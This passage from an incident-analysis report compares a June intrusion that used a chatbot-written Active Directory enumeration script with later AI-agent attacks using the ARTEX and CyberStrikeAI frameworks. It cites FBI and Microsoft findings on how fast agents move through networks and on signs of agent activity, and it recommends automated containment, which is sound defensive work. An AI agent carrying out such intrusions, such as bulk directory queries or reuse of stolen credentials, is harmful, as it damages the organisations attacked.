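Compared with what attackers were doing with AI by December, the June script was modest. It resembles the few cases of attackers using AI that Sophos found up to the end of June, in all of which a person remained in control. It does not support claims about autonomous attacks, and the later wave of such attacks is no reason to suspect an agent carried out the June intrusion.

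Intrusions like this one may well be more common than the publicity suggests, because copying a script from a chatbot takes no special software, leaves little evidence, and no longer makes news. No one has published a count that would test this.

Much of the June case still applies to attacks that use agents. The FBI lists stolen VPN configurations and leaked credentials among the ways ARTEX users get in. Once inside, they have run PowerShell scripts against domain controllers and listed more than 110,000 Active Directory objects. A rule that detects bulk directory queries is therefore still useful whether a person or an agent starts them.

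The half hour before the transfer tool appeared is a less reliable guide. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes Microsoft's analysis of an attack that used another framework, CyberStrikeAI, against an internet provider. The attackers were querying subscriber records within seven minutes of the first command that Microsoft recovered, and had reached three more servers within 13 minutes. A defender who was alerted at that first command but took 20 minutes to isolate the server would have been too late to prevent either. The FBI now recommends that organisations automate the first steps of containment, such as isolating a machine and revoking stolen credentials, and have people review them afterwards.

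An investigator who finds a directory script on FILES1 today should also check the activity around it. The FBI's December alert lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as common signs of an AI agent. A single script followed by half an hour with no new tool, as Huntress described, looks more like a person at work. If the logs instead show dozens of revised scripts, each arriving seconds after the last one failed, the practice should assume the attack has already spread beyond FILES1 and check its other machines at once.
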